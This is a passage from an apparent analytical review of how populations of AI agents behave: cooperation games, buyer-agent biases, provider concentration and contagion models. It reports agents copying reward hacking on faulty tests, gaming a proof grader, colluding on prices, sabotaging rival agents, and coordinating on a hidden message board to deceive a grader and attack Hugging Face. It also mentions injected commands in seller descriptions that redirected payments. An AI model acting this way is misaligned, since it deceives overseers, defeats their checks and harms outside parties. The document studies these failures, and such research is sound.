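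Each game lasted 20 rounds. The public goods game is the one with the doubled pot. In the collective risk game, each player can keep 1 unit or give it up to help prevent a disaster, and everyone gains 2 if at least half give theirs up. In the common-pool game, players take a small or a large amount from a stock that regrows, such as a forest. The stock lasts if everyone takes the small amount and disappears for good if everyone takes the large amount in the same round.

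The population had 512 users. In each generation, every user's agent played at least four games. Users then compared total payoffs, scaled from 0 to 1, with β set to 1. A user who copied another adopted the same model and attitude but drew a new strategy at random from those for that model and attitude. Occasionally a model or attitude changed at random. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total payoff and 100% at the highest.

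| Game | Cooperative share, groups of 4 | Cooperative share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfish strategies dominated in groups of 64 in all three games. In groups of four, cooperative strategies persisted in the public goods and common-pool games, but they exceeded the 50% expected if payoffs had no effect only in the common-pool game. In the collective risk game, only half of the players have to give up their unit to prevent the disaster. The cooperative strategies gave more often than necessary, so a selfish player could usually keep its unit without causing the disaster.

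The labels describe the instructions, which the strategies' behaviour did not always match. Groups of only Gemini's selfish strategies still did well in the public goods game, because those strategies often cooperated. In the common-pool game, a group of 64 of Gemini's cooperative strategies achieved only about half the possible welfare.

### Why small groups protect cooperation

In this experiment, agents that always pay into the pot lose to selfish ones in groups of any size. They can do better by making cooperation conditional, for example by paying in during the first round and continuing only while everyone else does. Four such agents earn 40 each over 20 rounds. A selfish agent that joins three of them earns 2.5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 21.5 in total. If a group contains any selfish agents, a conditional cooperator earns only 0.5 less than a selfish agent would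 in its place, because it loses only in the first round.

In groups of four, conditional cooperators do better on average than selfish agents once they make up about 30% of the population. In groups of 64, their share has to exceed 95%, because one selfish agent is enough to end cooperation for the whole group. In the public goods game, Gemini's cooperative strategies came closest to this strict rule of stopping when anyone is selfish, while Claude's and GPT's kept cooperating when a larger number of players were selfish.

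Willis and colleagues suggest a related explanation, group selection. By chance, some small groups consist entirely of cooperative agents, which do so well that other users copy them. If 60% of agents are cooperative, 13% of groups of four contain only cooperative agents, but practically no group of 64 does. Chance is probably not the whole explanation, because the results hardly changed when each agent played 16 games per generation instead of four, which averages out much of the luck. Conditional cooperators have an advantage even without luck if they are common enough.

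The comparison also changes the incentive to cooperate along with the size of the group. A player gets back half of the unit it contributes in a group of four, but only 1/32 of it in a group of 64.

### What do buyers' agents reward?

Customers decide which sellers' agents stay in business, and may use agents themselves. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated such a market. Agents for up to 100 customers searched among 300 restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an offer. A customer benefited only if the purchase included everything requested.

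The buyers' agents chose the first offer to arrive in 60% to 100% of cases. According to the paper's abstract, fast sellers have a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but for GPT-4.1, the least biased model, the first offer was only 4.5 times as likely to win as the third. The published rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each model made only about 15 purchases for each type of business. Position in the search results had little effect on the larger models' choices, though a small Qwen model chose the last of three identical businesses 57% to 67% of the time.

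More choice led to worse purchases. When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a small fraction of the businesses.

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses write descriptions containing fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about rivals or commands to the buyer's agent. With GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, the commands could redirect every payment to the dishonest business, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. All the models tested are now more than a year old.

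### From a buyer's bias to a seller's strategy

The businesses in this simulation did not adapt. If they could, a preference for early offers would reward fast sellers even when their offers were worse.

Suppose fast sellers reply at once with a mediocre offer, careful sellers take longer to make a better one, and each buyer's agent asks three sellers at random. If the agent always takes the first offer, a careful seller makes a sale only when all three are careful. When 10% of sellers are fast, they make 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of the sales. If each kind's share of sellers in the next round equals its share of sales in this one, as in the replicator equation, fast sellers grow from 10% to 27%, then 61%, then 94%.

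Suppose buyers' agents take the first offer with probability b and otherwise take the best one. Fast sellers die out if b is below one third and take over completely if b is above two thirds. In between, their share settles at 3b − 1.

An unbiased agent would choose the first of three equal offers a third of the time, so GPT-4.1's rate of 60% corresponds to b = 0.4, and fast sellers would settle at 20%. The summary on Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* page gives rates of 80% to 100% for five other models, so their b is at least 0.7 and only fast sellers would survive. This calculation assumes that the agents would pass up a better late offer as readily as an equal one. The tests of search position used identical businesses, and if the tests of offer order did too, the customer lost nothing by taking the first offer.

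A model update can also suddenly change which products buyers' agents choose. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a 2025 study of shopping agents, an AI that rewrote a product's description increased the product's market share by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average. But when the official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced the preview version, market shares shifted substantially, and the model went from favoring products in the bottom row of the page to favoring those in the top row. A seller that had adapted to the preview version could have lost its advantage even if its rivals had changed nothing.

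### Do users end up with a few providers?

Users who copy a successful agent may also choose the same provider. In Willis and colleagues' study, with groups of 64, GPT's selfish strategies came to make up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. When so many agents share a provider, they are more likely to fail at the same time, as with the shared price-reading error.

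*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) instead models users who learn from their own experience. Ten simulated users put factual questions to competing AI systems. Each user mostly chooses systems that have answered correctly before, but occasionally tries others. A system that succeeds early gets more questions from that user, and so more chances to strengthen the user's preference for it.

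Qwen3, the most accurate system, received 52% of the questions in its first 100 steps when it was present from the start, but only 36% when it entered after users had formed preferences. Shares proportional to accuracy would have been 33% and 29%, respectively. After the late entry, the chance that two random questions went to the same system rose from 19% to 24%, so concentration increased despite the new competitor. However, these results come from only ten users, who considered only whether answers were correct, not price, speed or anything else.

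Software can also serve many customers at once, which lets a few agents take most of the work. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated 100 agents that bid for jobs and built up reputations. The Gini coefficient measures concentration, and is 0 if all agents get equal amounts and close to 1 if one gets nearly everything. It was 0.70 with a single type of job and 0.24 with 64 types, because agents had a separate reputation for each type and could specialise. These agents acted at random, so the result reflects the market's rules and not language models' choices.

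Limited capacity works against concentration. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 language-model agents chose among 20 freight carriers for 30 days. On the first day, 34 to 38 of the GPT agents chose the same carrier. That carrier could not serve them all and raised its price, so later demand spread out, even to newcomers without ratings. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity cut concentration by a third, while mixing models from different companies had no clear effect. Capacity limits would do less to prevent concentration on an AI provider with plenty of computing power.

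Several models assume that users depend on a provider. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) adds obstacles to switching, such as software built around one AI model, because without them its providers would compete away all their profit and leave the market. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a single provider and examines how it could disadvantage firms that depend on its AI model. The paper notes that software for routing requests among several AI models weakens this dependence. Neither paper can show that a market will become concentrated, because both assume some of the conditions that would concentrate it.

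Real usage may be moving the other way, as *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that it has become more dispersed across developers. In the paper's theory, developers with similar strengths tend to build similar models, while those with different strengths can specialise.

### What could change the winner?

The simulated users in Willis and colleagues' model switch far more readily than most real users. They face no switching costs, feel no loyalty, and copy an equally successful user half the time. They also judge success imperfectly, and at β = 1 would copy even the least successful possible user 27% of the time. When the researchers made users respond more strongly to payoffs, the cooperative share generally fell further. If users compared agents once a month, 2,000 generations would take 167 years, and providers would replace their models many times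 before then. The researchers present the results as showing where selection pushes a population, not how quickly it gets there.

Payoffs may also depend on which agents are already common, so an early lead could decide which type wins. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents of one type might work better with their own kind. Suppose two agents of type A earn 2 each when they meet, two of type B earn 3 each, and a mixed pair earns 1 each. Type A then spreads whenever it makes up more than two thirds of the population, even though everyone would earn more if all agents were type B.

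Market rules can also reverse the ranking. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), four GPT-5.1 agents sold a repair-like service to four others for 16 rounds. Buyers could not tell which treatment they needed, so a seller could charge for the expensive one and provide the cheap one. With verification, sellers had to charge for the treatment they provided. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. The table gives a seller's average profit per round.

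| Rules | No stated goal | Told to maximise own profit | Told to care only about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.04 | 1.31 | −0.01 |
| Reputation | 2.17 | 1.57 | 0.93 |
| Verification | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1.15 |

Sellers with the first two kinds of instruction cheated most of the time, while those told to care about fairness rarely gave too little treatment. The fair sellers earned the most only when the rules included verification. Reputation alone did not put them ahead, because buyers chose mainly on price and kept returning to sellers that had cheated them. All four sellers in a market had the same instructions, so the profit comparison is between separate markets and doesn't show whether a fair seller would survive alongside three dishonest ones with lower prices.

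## Do large experiments and real incidents bear the models out?

Experiments and incidents with live agents confirm several of the models' mechanisms, but they rarely show how much each mechanism contributed. Agents copy one another's misconduct, make the same choice at the same moment and overload shared services. In most large cases, the agents ran on the same AI model and faced the same obstacle, so many might have behaved alike without any contact.

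### Cheating that agents copy

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code merely to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these instructions to pass the faulty test.

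Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, but the largest connected group had 256, and most of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Most of the experiments can show causation because Vaid decided what each agent would see. In one, every agent had the same problems and instructions, but each agent's record of its teammates' work contained zero to three cheats that an automatic check had accepted.

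| Model | Cheated after seeing no cheat | After seeing one | After seeing three | After three, if each acted independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | almost 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 89% |

The last column assumes, as epidemic models do, that each visible cheat is an independent chance of infection. For GPT-5.6 Terra, one visible cheat roughly halved the share of agents that stayed honest, from 83% to 42%. Under that assumption, two more would have cut the share to 11%, but 32% of agents stayed honest when three cheats were visible. One visible cheat was often enough to make an agent cheat, whereas agents with high thresholds would have waited for several others to cheat first. Further cheats had less effect than an epidemic model predicts, perhaps because some problems were harder to cheat on than others.

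One sentence in the instructions also caused agents to cheat without any contact with other agents. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and weren't given that sentence. If every agent in a population received the sentence, it would act as a common shock.

The AI models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In an epidemic model, such agents are immune, and each one lowers the branching ratio. Vaid warns that this ranking may not hold elsewhere, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

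### Contagion or clustering in networks of 256?

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 other planted agents always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

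That comparison is weaker evidence of contagion than the experiments with prepared records, because Vaid chose where to put the first cheater, but after that, what an agent saw depended on what its neighbours did. Agents with a cheating neighbour may have been in later rounds, or in networks where more agents were inclined to cheat anyway.

The first-round figure shows that contact can't be the whole explanation. Each network had 191 agents that were not planted, so 11% is about 21 agents. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at least 15 agents cheated without having seen a cheat. That is about 8% of the agents with no cheating neighbour, four times the overall average of 2%.

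Another of Vaid's experiments suggests why. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. Correct code always fails that test, so most agents in the networks probably saw their neighbours fail. That would be enough to explain most of the first-round cheating. Contagion probably contributed to the later growth, because the controlled experiments show that seeing another agent cheat causes more cheating. To measure how much it contributed, Vaid would have needed matching networks without a planted cheater.

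The outcome also depended on the task. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions involved cheating. On the first, cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where linked agents had neighbours in common, but the experiment was too small to establish that the type of network made a difference.

### What stopped the copying

Detecting cheats did not reliably stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. The safeguard that tracks individual claims had a similar weakness when it let rejected claims through. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

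Warnings worked well if they came early. When an unlabelled record showed one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team's chat reduced that to 12, and two reduced it to 2. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In the large networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating at 12% instead of 30%. A Hawkes process leaves out influences like these, which make further cheating less likely.

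Cheating carried over to new tasks mainly within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on their next problem, even with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent continued from the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new session therefore works much like recovery in an epidemic model, although deployed agents that keep long memories may recover less easily.

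In another study, of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs, a cheat spread through a shared library of results. According to the website tbreak, the agents solved 37 problems honestly, then cleared the remaining 34 in 27 minutes after one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. About 24% of the agents audited the false proofs, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheat. The library was a hub that every agent read, so the cheat did not have to pass through a long chain of agents.

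### Shared markets, queues and code

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes smaller experiments with copies of the company's Claude models. In one, between three and eight agents with the same wholesale costs competed on price. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. This supports the theory of tacit collusion, which requires sellers to see each other's price cuts. Anthropic doesn't give prices for each number of sellers, so readers can't tell whether eight charged less than three.

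In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. The overload models start with a service that breaks down, shifting its work to other services. Here, the agents caused the overload by competing for places, so a forecast based on their normal load would not have predicted it.

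Anthropic's agents also made identical choices where people would probably have differed. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name. This supports the common-shock models, although the shared name did little harm. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models.

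The game-building experiments are a rare test of how team size affects live agents. As teams grew from 10 to 80 agents, the share of proposed code changes that made it into the finished program fell, and it fell steeply for the older models. Newer models got most of their changes accepted, but usually by keeping to their own files. This left fewer links between agents, which avoided conflicts but gave up much of the benefit of working together. Only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still got most of its changes accepted.

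### True information that fails to spread

Most models of spread describe how far a false claim travels, but a group can also fail because true information doesn't spread among its members. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew facts that the others didn't, and together these pointed to the right one. Groups using the most capable model chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups using the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

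The task was designed to mislead, so these rates don't describe ordinary group decisions. But they show that adding links between agents may not improve accuracy even if every link works, because agents may not mention the decisive fact or may not argue for it when most other agents seem to disagree. The calculation that weighs extra checking against extra contagion doesn't account for this.

Anthropic also gave three agents incompatible orders, each to rewrite the same program in a different language. The agents did not know about one another at first. Every AI model tested came to treat the other agents' work as sabotage and sabotaged them in return, including by locking them out. Nearly all runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or not at all. None of the main families of mathematical models fits this well. The escalation resembles a Hawkes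 process in that each attack triggers more, but a Hawkes process cannot represent agents ending the conflict by truce.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents outside such set tasks. They gave six agents their own email accounts, files and chat channels and ran them for two weeks, while twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. *Agents of Chaos* documents eleven cases, in which agents obeyed strangers, disclosed private information, got stuck in loops and passed unsafe practices to one another. The cases show that such failures can happen with realistic tools, but not how often they happen, because the researchers were looking for failures and a single example was enough to count as a case.

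The trial is also too small to test predictions about cascades. Four agents shared one chat server and two shared another, so a problem that stayed on one server could reach at most three other agents. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely took the initiative even when told to act on their own. Models in which agents act in every round may therefore overstate how active such agents were in early 2026.

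### Twelve hundred agents and one message board

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices.

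OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave messages for others in a software service they all used. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined in. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Almost all of them ran on the same unreleased research model.

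These agents first picked up from one another the aim of deceiving the program they thought would grade them. Later they also picked up the attack, which they hoped would reveal how that program worked. Both spread through a message board that any agent could read once it had found it, so a single message could reach hundreds of agents. On 11 July, after one agent showed that a break-in was possible, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

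A threshold model predicts such a jump once enough agents have joined. But it could also happen if hundreds of agents read the same news and each decided separately that the attack was now worth trying. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the grading, 25 as following another agent's assignment or dividing up the work, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The investigators did not check these labels in detail, and an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Still, the labels suggest that a shared incentive mattered at least as much as imitation.

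In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson adds that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have influenced agents that were unusually easy to influence. OpenAI's figures support this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

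Over 90% of the agents active on the board that day joined the attack, but if OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them ever used the board. Nearly all of the transcripts came from agents that had used it, so there is no comparison group for estimating how much the board changed an agent's behaviour.

Some agents also invented the same thing independently. One set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently came up with the idea by itself, and others clearly copied it only several hours after that. Someone who only counted mailboxes would have attributed the second one to contagion.

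OpenAI had removed an earlier board, without understanding its importance, when it rebuilt the service after an outage on 4 July. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents had a new board. This didn't require any messages to survive from the old board, because the cause was something the agents had in common. OpenAI believes that training agents to work in teams had taught them to look for ways to communicate even when working alone.

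The incident also fits poorly with models in which agents act only in their own interest. Some agents risked or gave up their own tasks to gather information for others, which an evolutionary model based on individual payoffs would not have predicted. Agents generally did not take advantage of others' work without contributing. Some refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher.

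A contagion model fitted to the number of active agents could also lead to the wrong explanation of how the attack ended. Activity dropped sharply on 12 July because many agents stopped at the same moment, probably when an outside process shut them down. In the fitted curve, this drop would look like recovery or a shortage of susceptible agents.

The agents' rates of participation also don't carry over to ordinary use, because OpenAI had switched off many safeguards for the test. It later found that its standard instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems in such a test. It also found that agents given more computing effort were more likely to join the board. A model with one fixed transmission probability would therefore be wrong if the settings changed.

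### Who answers whom on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provides records of a much larger population. In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) report 1.6 million registered agents between January and March 2026, of which about 174,000 were active. The median agent contributed only four posts or comments, according to *Form Without Function* (2026).

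Replies on Moltbook form a very uneven network. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) maps 5,981 agents and about 70,000 links between them. Agents replied to an average of 11.7 others (median 1) and received replies from an average of 11.7 (median 6). A few accounts did most of the replying. Only about 20% of links went both ways, compared with 30% to 70% in some human networks.

Posts received an average of 7.7 direct replies, while comments received only 0.07. If 0.07 is treated as a branching ratio, the average post would draw a total of 7.7 / (1 − 0.07), or about 8.3, replies, which fits the shallow threads in the first week's data. Attention spreads widely from a post and then stops, as in a broadcast, although we can't tell from replies whether readers later acted on what they read.

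Datasets differ on how often agents replied to posts at all. Lu and colleagues report that 93.5% of 2.36 million posts received no reply, which leaves about 153,000 that did. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts about 235,000 posts with comments by 8 February alone. Both figures can be right only if the researchers counted different things or one dataset is incomplete.

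Studies of Moltbook agree that a few agents, the hubs, are very well connected at any given time. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) also finds several distinct communities of fairly similar size. However, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found no agents that remained central from day to day. This complicates a prediction by Passaro and colleagues, whose simulations showed that a convention is easiest to overturn from the hubs. On Moltbook, an attacker might not keep a hub's position for long, and a defender could not rely on protecting a fixed list of agents. Nobody has tested the prediction there by planting a rival convention.

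It is also unclear how much of this behaviour comes from the agents rather than from people. Lu and colleagues found that 35% of the agents whose profiles they checked had verified accounts on the social network X, which they treat as a sign of a human operator. A verified account identifies an owner, but not which posts the owner dictated. They also flagged 66% of agents for at least one sign of coordination, such as duplicated text or synchronised posting, though a schedule could produce some of these signs without any human plan. Removing the flagged agents cut the average thread from about ten participants to between five and six, so any estimate of contagion on Moltbook depends heavily on which accounts researchers remove.

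### How missing records distort the estimates

Without a record of which agents saw which messages, analysts can easily mistake a shared cause or coincidence for contagion. Suppose 10% of agents fail independently and each agent has six neighbours. By chance alone, 47% of the failed agents (1 − 0.9⁶) will have at least one failed neighbour. An analyst who treats every such case as transmission will wrongly attribute almost half of the failures to contagion. Missing records can also hide real contagion, because an agent that fails after reading a false claim in an unrecorded file will seem to have failed independently.

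Failures that stay small are even less likely to enter the records, which makes cascades look more contagious than they are. Suppose each failure causes an average of 0.5 more, with the number following a Poisson distribution. The average incident then involves two agents. If companies report only incidents involving ten or more agents, the public sees about one in 73 incidents, and those involve 13 agents on average. An analyst who took them as typical would solve 1/(1 − b) = 13 and estimate the branching ratio b at 0.92 instead of 0.5.

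Some smaller cases have surfaced. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and communicated through about 18,000 posts on a German message board. In late May, OpenAI's staff had seen agents using an improvised message board. On 27 June an alert led them to similar activity, but they let the test continue. Without the July attack, these earlier events might never have become public. Nobody knows how many similar groups formed and broke up without attacking anyone.

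Incomplete records can also make the danger look smaller. If an operator shuts agents down halfway through an outbreak, its recorded size is only a minimum, so an average of such sizes underestimates how far outbreaks would spread without intervention. A short trial with a few agents may also miss a rare cascade that would affect almost every agent in a larger population. These errors need not cancel out, because they can affect different estimates. Companies' public incidents can lead to overestimates of how often small failures grow, while their internal tests can lead to underestimates of how large the worst failure could be.

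Finally, nearly all comparisons between models and incidents are made after the event, when an analyst can choose the model that fits best. If eight unrelated models each have a 20% chance of matching an incident by luck, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 that groups of agents could develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single member had, but they gave no rate or size that the July incident could confirm or refute. Vaid is an exception and recorded a numerical range for each hypothesis before running the experiment. No comparable forecast appears to exist for a deployed population.
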